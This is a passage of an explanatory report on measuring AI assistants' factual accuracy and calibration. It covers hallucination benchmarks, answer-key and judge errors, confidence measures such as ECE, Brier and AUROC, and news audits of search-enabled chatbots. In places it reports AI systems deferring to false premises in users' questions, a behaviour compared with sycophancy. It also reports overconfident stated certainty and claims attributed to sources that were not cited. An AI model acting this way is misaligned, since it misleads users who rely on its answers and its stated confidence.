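Most of the improvement between the two Anthropic models came from more right answers. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and about 31% wrong, while Fable 5.1 got 67% right and about 24% wrong on the same version of the test. When Fable 5.1 didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 73% of the time instead of abstaining, compared with about 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus. That fits the argument that developers have had more reason to raise accuracy than to teach models to abstain. The results for Google's two models show that a different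 balance is possible.

The incentive seems to be changing. Artificial Analysis combines its tests into a widely cited ranking, the Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives AA-Omniscience accuracy 10% of the weight in that ranking and the hallucination rate another 5%, with lower rates scoring higher. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, a penalty for errors inside a mainstream benchmark, though accuracy still has twice the weight.

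### Versions and settings

Scores from the two versions of AA-Omniscience are not comparable. For version 1.1, released in October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy for models, along with the 600 it had published. It also corrected ambiguous or faulty questions and added new ones, for a total of 3,000. Most models score lower on the new version. Fable 5.1's score rose from 43 to 46, but this doesn't show that the model improved, since the questions were different.

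Scores also depend on how much reasoning a model is set to do, and Artificial Analysis lists the same model several times with different amounts. Claude Opus 5.5's index of 48 comes from one setting and its headline accuracy of 66% from another, so subtracting the index from the accuracy wouldn't give its share of errors.

Several Claude results also carry the label "fallback", which means that a second model answers when the first refuses. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes the effect on Claude Fable 5, which declines some questions under Anthropic's protective policies. When Vals AI, another testing company, let Claude Opus 4.8 retry the refused questions, the score on a set of graduate-level science questions was 93.18%. It fell to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The higher score combines answers from both models, while the lower one mostly reflects what Fable 5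 was willing to answer rather than what it knew.

Rankings also vary by subject. At launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. The overall leader was therefore not the best model for both doctors and lawyers.

### Long answers, one claim at a time

An assistant's usual reply contains many claims to check, unlike the answer to a short question. FActScore, a method from 2023, splits a generated biography into atomic claims and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. A biography with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 90%.

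Used alone, this measure favors short replies. A reply with only three claims, all supported, scores 100%, although it may be much less useful than a longer one. In 2024, Google researchers published LongFact, a set of open-ended questions, along with a score that addresses this problem. The tester chooses K, the number of supported claims a good answer should contain. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1, and the final score is the harmonic mean of recall and the share of claims that are supported. With K at 20, the biography gets 0.9 on both, so its final score is 0.9. The three-claim reply gets 1 for support but only 0.15 for recall, so its final score is 0.26.

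The share of true claims can also make long answers look safer than they are, because many answers can contain a false claim even when nearly all claims are true. If each claim has a 98% chance of being true and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has no errors only 67% of the time. The real figure would usually be higher because errors often cluster, as when one mistaken identity makes a whole paragraph wrong.

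One of the four tests in Google's FACTS suite takes the stricter approach (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). Models answer questions about images, and human annotators list the facts a complete answer needs. To pass, a response must satisfy an AI judge that it covers the essential facts and that nothing in it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge.

In one example, a model described a mural by the artist Kay Rosen and covered all four essential facts, but it said her signature was white text in the corner of the mural, when her name is in black text below it. That one error made the whole description fail, although a claim-by-claim average would have given it a high score. Under this strict rule, the best accuracy on the test was 46.9%.

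The suite's other tests cover memory, search and grounding, which means keeping a long answer within what a supplied document says. A grounded answer is supported but not necessarily true. Selected results from the December 2025 launch, before the release of today's leading models, were:

| Model | Memory | Search | Grounding | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
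| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% | 41.5% |

The ranking changes from column to column. GPT-5 mini is nearly 50 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on memory, yet ahead of it on search. Gemini 3 Pro is much better than its predecessor on memory and search but worse on grounding. The suite's headline score averages the four columns and hides these differences. (The memory and search tests use different questions, so the gap between them isn't a measurement of how much search helps.)

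Google's own models took the top two places overall. Some of the questions are private, and Kaggle, which Google owns, runs all the evaluations. Keeping questions private makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the full answer key.

Professional documents need a different kind of check. In a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, a panel of three AI judges scores each piece of work against a list of requirements. Version 1.1 also compares the work with its source documents. Work that meets every requirement still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, which here includes statements the sources don't support.

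### When the answer key is wrong

OpenAI checked the SimpleQA answer key by giving 1,000 of the questions to a third annotator. The grading model marked 56 of the annotator's answers wrong, and Wei and colleagues reviewed them all. The grader was wrong in 15 cases, and the annotator had answered incompletely or misread a source in 13. The other 28 were due to faults in the data, so the researchers estimate the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. Some questions didn't specify whether a distance was for driving or flying. Another had two right answers because an exhibition had shown John Lennon's Rolls-Royce in two different years.

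If 3% of a test's answer key is wrong, it hardly matters when models score 40%. But when they score 95%, mistakes in the key could account for most of the answers marked wrong.

Making a benchmark harder tends to increase the share of faulty questions. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 questions are marked against a wrong answer, and models get half of the other 970 right. If the testers then drop every question that the models got right, 485 sound questions remain. All 30 faulty ones remain too, because a correct answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. The faulty share rises from 3% to 5.8%. If the models had got 90% of the sound questions right, it would have risen to 24%.

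This may partly explain why Haas and colleagues removed as many as 12% of their questions over conflicting sources. By then they had already favoured questions that three leading models got wrong. Their standard was also stricter, since they could remove a question even if its answer key was defensible. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 54.0% to 58.4% as they removed disputed questions and introduced ranges for numerical answers, with no change to the model. It fell to 55.6% when they dropped the easiest questions.

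Even with a careful answer key, a judge can penalise a reasonable answer. One FACTS question shows a Mexican locomotive and asks what it is and what year "it" was introduced, which the key gives as 1949. The model identified the locomotive but wrote that its model line dated from 1939 and the unit itself was built in 1945. The judge marked this as a contradiction, though part of the disagreement may come from the ambiguity of "introduced".

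### When the judge is wrong

AI judges are fairly reliable on short answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two. To find difficult cases, Haas and colleagues had the grader mark the same responses ten times with high randomness, then read those whose marks varied most. The grader was inconsistent about correct answers with extra information, approximate numbers, and replies that avoided the question without quite refusing. They also closed a loophole by counting a response that lists several candidate answers as not attempted unless it commits to one.

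Longer responses are harder to judge. On the FACTS image questions, Cheng and colleagues compared the automated judge's verdicts with human ones. The judge flagged 78% of the contradictions that people had found, but people agreed with only 63% of the contradictions it flagged.

Errors like these shrink the measured differences between models. In the same comparison, the judge passed 82% of the material that people considered free of contradictions, and wrongly passed 22% of the rest. If one model's responses are truly free of contradictions 80% of the time and another's 60%, a judge with those error rates for both models will report 70% and 58%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, and the better model loses more. If the judge is harsher on one company's style of writing, it could also rank the models in the wrong order.

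A judge might also favour answers from its own model family. Artificial Analysis reduces this risk in some of its open-ended tests by using panels of three judges from different companies. AA-Omniscience uses a single grader, which is easier to defend because the grader only compares a short answer with an answer key. The original grader was a Gemini model, chosen because it agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives did. The current grader is an OpenAI model.

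Replacing the grader can change scores too. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders behind its Intelligence Index in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed much the same. A one- or two-point lead over a model graded at a different time is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

### Why these are not everyday error rates

AA-Omniscience's questions are meant to be ones that only an expert could answer, and its makers removed those that models answered easily. Claude Fable 5.1's 22% error rate on the benchmark therefore doesn't mean that it gets 22% of its users' questions wrong. SimpleQA's annotators likewise had to write questions that at least one of four models answered incorrectly. A question that every model could answer was useless for comparing them, even if it was typical of what people ask.

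An assistant's overall error rate for a user can be far below its benchmark rate. If 5% of someone's questions are as hard as those on AA-Omniscience, and the assistant gets 22% of those and 1% of the others wrong, its overall error rate is about 2%. The 5% and 1% are invented, and the real figures would vary widely between users. Someone who asks mostly about obscure case law could see an error rate much closer to the benchmark's.

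The FACTS memory test is closer to ordinary use, because Cheng and colleagues based its 2,104 questions on subjects that many users had shown interest in. They confirmed that Wikipedia contains every answer, so the models had probably seen the facts during training. Because popular subjects produced easy questions, they chose the least frequent topics that qualified, then kept only the questions that were difficult for a group of open models.

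Measuring the error rate in everyday use would require a random sample of real conversations, including the easy ones. They would have to come from the product as people use it, with web search on whenever users have it on. Checkers would have to examine the whole reply, since a user may act on a detail they never asked about, and record how much each error matters.

Models could score worse on such a sample than on the benchmarks in some respects, because real users ask questions that short-question tests exclude: ones that are vague, rest on a false assumption or have an answer that changed recently. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones.

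## Does an assistant's stated confidence show which answers to trust?

A user who knows that a model gets 22% of hard questions wrong still can't pick out the wrong answers. A confidence value attached to each answer might help, but only if the model is more confident when it is right. A user who accepted the confident answers and doubted the rest would then have a high *r* and a low *w* in the formula for net knowledge gain.

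### Measuring calibration

A single answer can't show whether a model is well calibrated, because an answer given at 90% confidence is either right or wrong. Testers therefore sort many answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and calculate the share of right answers in each. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average confidence in the bin. The points for a well-calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

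Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N)·|conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin *b*, N is the total, and conf_b and acc_b are the bin's average confidence and accuracy. The Brier score uses no bins. It averages the squared difference between the confidence in each answer, p_i, and the outcome, y_i, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

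Brier = (1/N)·Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Zero is the best possible result on both measures.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and 70 are right. They all fall in one bin, so the ECE is |0.9 − 0.7|, or 0.2. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, to the Brier total, and each wrong one adds 0.9², or 0.81. The Brier score is the average, (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81)/100, or 0.25. A stated confidence of 50% on every answer would have given the same Brier score. With a stated confidence of 70% on every answer, the ECE would have been zero and the Brier score 0.21.

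If a model gives every answer the same confidence *p* and is right with frequency *q*, its Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term, 0.04 in the example, measures miscalibration and falls to zero when the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The second term, 0.21, remains because the model gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 92% confidence, all correct, and 50 at 98%, of which 45 are correct. If all 100 answers go in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is zero. If each group has its own bin, the ECE is 0.08.

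### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

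A model can have calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. These two invented models are each right on 70 of 100 questions:

| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| B | 99% | 95% | 0.28 | 0.27 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 30 answers are wrong. Model B is badly overconfident. A user who learned to distrust any of its answers with a stated confidence below 99% would catch every error, but a user who took 95% at face value would believe all 30 wrong answers.

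Mathematics provides a real example of poor calibration with useful discrimination. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance of success on each. They excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty. The average stated chance on the other 87 was 62%, which implies about 54 successes, but the model solved nine.

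Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the roughly 0.09 that a flat forecast of 10% would have scored. But its AUROC was 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. It solved 6 of the 26 problems it had rated at 70% or higher, and only 3 of the other 61. A mathematician could therefore use the ratings to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many it would solve. The evidence is limited, because there were only nine successes and some of the problems had related solutions. Predicting success at research also differs from judging an answer already given.

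### Where a confidence value comes from

One source is the probability that the model computes for each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Open questions are harder because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, and the probability is split between them. A common solution is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and calculate:

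confidence = P(Yes)/(P(Yes) + P(No))

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested token probabilities on five open models and seven tasks, using the yes-or-no question for the open-ended tasks. The models' average AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.81 and their average ECE from 0.11 to 0.26. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but tended to be near 0 or 1. Companies often don't give outsiders access to these probabilities.

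Users can instead ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, but the reply may be uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-trained models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. It also cites Miao and Ungar's finding that the signals for calibration and for stated confidence are separate inside the model. So a model that gives an uninformative percentage may still have a better internal signal of whether it is right.

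A third method is to ask the same question repeatedly and see how often the answers agree. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over all the groups. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, with p_c as the share of answers in group *c*, the calculation is:

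semantic entropy = −Σ p_c·ln p_c

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. These values can rank answers by risk, but they aren't probabilities and must be converted to probabilities before they can be calibrated.

The method is meant to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the right mutation, KRAS G12C, on one attempt and G12D on another. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. A measure that treated different wordings as different answers reached 0.69, and asking the model to judge its own answer reached 0.70. The models dated from around 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues noted that self-judgment seemed to improve with model size.

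Like the two-answer filter of Kalai and colleagues, semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats. It can also raise false alarms. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1 October 1998" in some answers and "1998" in others, the method counted these as different meanings and flagged the answer. Users can try a rough version of the method by asking the same question in several new chats. If the answers conflict, they have good reason to check another source.

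### How well recent models do

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of stated percentages. It gave 15 models 200 private four-choice questions, three times each, and asked for an answer and a percentage confidence. Random guessing at 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, while five models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, although it was one of Google's newer models. Most of its stated confidence values were either close to 25% or above 80%.

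The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as the quality of confidence estimates, so it does not measure calibration alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer, it would have scored 0.143 (lower is better). Its actual score was 28% lower, so its stated confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

A human volunteer did better by this standard. With internet access and one minute per question, the volunteer got 70.5% right. Stating 70.5% confidence in every answer would have given a score of 0.208, and the volunteer scored 0.105, about half that. One person is too few for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that the top models' scores come more from their accuracy than from lower confidence in their wrong answers.

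The questions were also unusual. Some asked for a particular word in a novel, and others for facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The best models sensibly stated about 25% confidence on the unknowable questions, although they guessed right more often than that. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but was slightly worse (0.121) at the high one.

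### What post-training does to calibration

Base models are often well calibrated when confidence is measured by how often their repeated answers agree. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia, SimpleQA and mathematics. Their explanation resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument for why pretraining keeps δ small, but it applies to the meaning of answers rather than their exact wording. The explanation requires that the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing one.

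Training on human preferences aims to make preferred answers more likely, and nothing in that goal keeps a model's probabilities in line with its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters: the base model, a version trained further on example answers, and that second version after training on preferences. The third was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Across more than 650 experiments, they found that post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

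Written reasoning can instead make a model underconfident. When base models reasoned step by step on mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a smaller share of the sampled answers than that accuracy would justify. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation requires a model to predict its final answer before reasoning, which models usually can't do.

Xie and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning and preference training cause overconfidence, but their experiment supports this less clearly than their abstract suggests. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in three ways on the same tasks:

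| Version | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| More reinforcement learning | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Preference training | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| Training on example answers | 0.034 | 0.879 |

Calibration error fell with both of the middle two methods, and discrimination got worse only with preference training, although Xie and colleagues write in the abstract that both methods "degraded confidence reliability". They attribute the lower calibration error to higher accuracy, which brought accuracy closer to confidence that was already too high. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment could not show the effect of that first round.

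The last row is better evidence that a developer can repair calibration after reinforcement learning. However, the extra training covered the same tasks as the test, including practice at judging answers, so the improvement may not carry over to other subjects. Instruction tuning also trains a model on examples, but *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that it generally weakened calibration, and that longer training on a small dataset usually made calibration worse.

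Better confidence values can also help an assistant decide when to search. On trivia questions, Xie and colleagues had the repaired model fetch documents only when its confidence was below 0.7. It searched for 58% of the questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain it would have got by searching for all of them. In the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions searched only from 25% to 31%, because few of its confidence values fell between those two thresholds.

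### What the wording conveys to readers

Users rarely see these numbers, so they have to judge an answer by how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much information about an answer's reliability users miss as a result in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Their two main experiments included 301 people in the United States. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities, which the participants never saw.

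In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 people read versions of three different lengths that said "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers then simulated an assistant whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the estimates from cases where the two agreed.

| Confidence measured | GPT-3.5 ECE | GPT-3.5 AUROC | PaLM 2 ECE | PaLM 2 AUROC | GPT-4o-mini ECE | GPT-4o-mini AUROC |
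|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.751 | 0.154 | 0.746 | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| Readers, ordinary wording | 0.264 | 0.589 | 0.291 | 0.602 | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 | 0.225 | 0.652 | 0.111 | 0.689 |

With ordinary wording, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although all three models' internal confidence separated them much better. The gap in calibration between readers and models was wide for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 but small for GPT-4o-mini. The choice of questions probably also added to the readers' overconfidence. The study included many hard questions to cover the full range of model confidence, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 63% on the selected trivia questions, compared with 85% on a larger sample. Readers who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident.

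Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. AUROC, which measures that ability and is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". This difference is too small to show that either was better.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved both measures. The researchers chose the cut-offs between the three phrases using the same data on which they measured the improvement, which tends to exaggerate it. But for GPT-3.5, the average results over all the cut-offs they tried (an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649) were still better than those for ordinary wording.

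In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves. Wording that matched the model's confidence helped them judge the model's answers, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is little help to someone who has no better answer. It would help more if they could look the answer up, which these experiments didn't test.

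The wording of deployed assistants varies with whether they search. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 real Google queries to GPT-4o-mini, with and without web search, and to Google Search, which shows AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above some of its results. They counted tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and certainty words, such as "always" and "never", as shares of all words:

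| | GPT-4o-mini without search | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative words | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Certainty words | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Average length in words | 87 | 140 | 83 |

Compared with GPT-4o-mini without search, the share of tentative words was 40% lower with search and 60% lower in AI Overviews. The share of certainty words was also lower, by 30% and 50%. Huang and colleagues conclude that search removes hedging while preserving the language of confidence, although both kinds of words became rarer. They base this on the ratio of certainty words to tentative ones, which rose from 0.39 to 0.49 in both search systems, a modest shift towards assertiveness.

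Much of the change in GPT-4o-mini is due to its longer answers with search. Multiplying the averages gives roughly two tentative words per answer both with and without search. AI Overviews contained fewer than one per answer, but they appeared for only 57.8% of the queries, and Google may show them more often when a question has a clear answer. In technology, AI Overviews hedged 64% less than GPT-4o-mini with search, while in education, history and business there was almost no difference.

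A word count can't show whether the remaining hedges are attached to the uncertain claims. "Perhaps her best-known novel" counts as tentative even if every fact in the sentence is certain. Less hedging would also be appropriate if search made the answers more accurate. Huang and colleagues did not check whether the answers were true, so their results show that the tone changed but not whether it became overconfident.

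## How accurate are assistants that search the web, and do their citations support them?

Searching the web gives an assistant facts that its training text lacked, but the assistant then has to find the right page, read it correctly and link to it, and it can fail at each step. Four audits between May 2025 and April 2026 tested how well deployed systems do this. Two asked chatbots questions about the news, and two examined Google's AI Overviews.

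### Right answers about the day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about events that the BBC had typically reported within the previous 24 hours. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers collected articles from the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. A Gemini model turned each day's articles into 25 questions per service, for a total of 2,100. Each question had five options and was about a detail such as a figure, a place or a quotation. For example, one question was which city had hosted the second round of US-brokered peace talks between Russia and Ukraine. The wrong options were mistakes a careless reader might make, such as a slightly different number or the wrong speaker. All six chatbots answered every question with their own web search switched on.

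| Chatbot | Right answers | Answers with at least one link |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% |

(Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok 4 means little.)

Search raised accuracy on the English questions from 51–61% to 89–97%. Random guessing would have scored 20%, and background knowledge probably explains much of the remaining accuracy without search, since many stories were new developments in familiar events.

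Having five answer options to choose from also helped the assistants. In April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked the questions with and without the options and collected 850 pairs of answers. Without the options, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%, so the share of wrong answers more than doubled. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 percentage points, Grok 4 lost 13 and GPT-4o mini lost 22, but the assistants' ranking stayed the same. People don't normally give a chatbot a list of options, so the lower figures are a better guide to ordinary use, although they come from a single day.

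An answer counted as right if it matched the BBC article. One article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, so a chatbot that chose the option matching the usual figure of 4,096 km was marked wrong. Such cases were rare, but they matter more when a chatbot makes few errors. The chatbots didn't have to find the BBC article itself. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and was still right 90% of the time, so other pages must often have contained the same facts.

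Suzgun and colleagues did not test people on the same questions because they could not organise it quickly enough to keep up with the news. The results therefore don't show whether someone with a search engine would have done better or worse than the assistants.

### Why searching fails

Three AI judges sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause, and at least two of them agreed on 91%. Search problems accounted for over 70% of the errors. In 39% of all errors, the chatbot had found nothing useful, and in another 33% it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. Only 3% came from misreading the correct source. In 8%, the chatbot overrode what it had found with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. Gemini 3 Pro did this more than the others, in 21% of its errors. Most of the rest were badly formatted answers and facts attached to the wrong person, place or organisation.

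An error from the second group may not be a false statement. A BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners. English-language maritime sources give 10–12%, but for a different scope and date. Chatbots that found those sources repeated their figure, so their answer was supported by its source but inaccurate according to the answer key. That answer would mislead a user who wanted to know what the BBC had reported, but might not mislead one with a general interest in merchant shipping.

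The chatbots made the most errors of this and other kinds in Hindi. Their accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages, and Hindi was every chatbot's worst language. GPT-4o mini did especially poorly, but the other five chatbots together made about 20 errors a day in 125 Hindi answers, compared with 7 to 10 in each of the other languages.

The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, so the problem was probably the sources they found. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were all within 2.4 points of English, so the problem isn't common to all languages other than English. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that search systems index Hindi script less well or handle the spelling of Hindi names badly.

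Two features of the study could exaggerate the gap. BBC Hindi publishes more about local events, transport and education, and the chatbots did worse on these topics in every language. Comparing articles on the same topic narrowed the gap but did not close it. The second feature is that all the questions were sent from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages. Users in India might therefore get better answers than these results suggest, but nobody has yet repeated the test from there.

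### Questions that contain a mistake

People often misremember the news, so their questions can contain errors. To test how assistants handle such questions, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions from the English service. One altered question asked who was in a group of six people who survived an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The BBC article described the nine people who died, and one option matched that description word for word. A sixth option said there was not enough information to answer.

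Four chatbots each answered 100 of these questions. On ordinary questions from the same days, they had been right 88% to 96% of the time.

| Chatbot | Right answers | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

Guessing among six options would give 17%, so GPT-5 did barely better than chance. It let the false detail pass in 64% of cases. Suzgun and colleagues compare this with sycophancy, but here the chatbot defers to the user's factual claims instead of their opinions, and then looks for material that fits those claims.

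The middle column is harder to interpret than the last one because Suzgun and colleagues count an answer as right in one place if the chatbot rejects the false premise or recovers the true facts, but elsewhere equate being right with abstaining. If only abstaining counted, a chatbot that explained the mistake and then chose the option the user seemed to have in mind would have scored nothing, although its user would be well informed. This may explain part of the gap between Claude's 78% and 46%. How often the chatbot points out the mistake matters more to a user.

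These questions were also designed to mislead, and nobody knows how often real questions contain such errors. If one news question in twenty did, GPT-5's overall accuracy would fall only from 88% to about 85%. The harm would be mostly to people who were already mistaken, and they would probably become more confident in their mistake.

Chatbots did better in a test that used well-known falsehoods. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. Overall, the chatbots challenged the false claims more often than the search engines did. For example, all six caught the false premise in a question that asked why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery, which Russia had shelled.

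The two results are compatible. Journalists often publish corrections of widespread falsehoods, which a search can find, but no correction exists for a detail that a researcher has just changed. The NPR test is small, but unlike most audits, it includes ordinary search engines for comparison.

### What journalists object to

Journalists judged whole answers instead of single facts for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The BBC led the study, which involved 22 broadcasters from 18 countries working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches by their audiences, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

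Then 271 journalists rated the answers without being told which assistant had written them. They looked for problems with accuracy, sources, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and slant added by the assistant. An accuracy problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader.

Of the 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem. Problems with sources were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Including minor problems, 81% of answers had at least one problem.

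The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), treats the 45% figure as the rate at which assistants misrepresent the news. That overstates the finding, because an answer without a link could count as having a significant sourcing problem even if every word was true. The 20% figure is closer to a rate of misleading errors, though it includes altered quotations as well as wrong facts.

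The published counts show how far accuracy and sourcing can diverge:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sources | Factual accuracy, without the separate check of quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini was by far the worst of the four assistants on sources, but the best on facts. Its quotations were less reliable, and with quotations included, all four had accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with significant problems would fall from 45% to 34%, and the share with significant sourcing problems would fall from 31% to 18%.

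The wording of the broadcasters' questions may have made Gemini look worse. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", because the broadcasters wanted to see how assistants handled their work. Gemini often wrote "according to" the broadcaster and then linked to another site or to nothing. It made wrong or uncheckable claims of this kind in 54% of its answers, while no other assistant did so in more than 4%. The EBU thinks the instruction may be the reason, but that is a less convincing explanation for the 42% of Gemini's answers that had no link to any specific page.

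Many of the factual errors were outdated claims. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Other errors misstated the law. Perplexity wrote that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it. The share of answers with a significant problem, not counting problems with sources, varied widely by type of question. It was 9% for how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup, 47% for the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, and 40% for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The Orbán question has no answer key, so the rating depends on what the journalist considers a fair summary.

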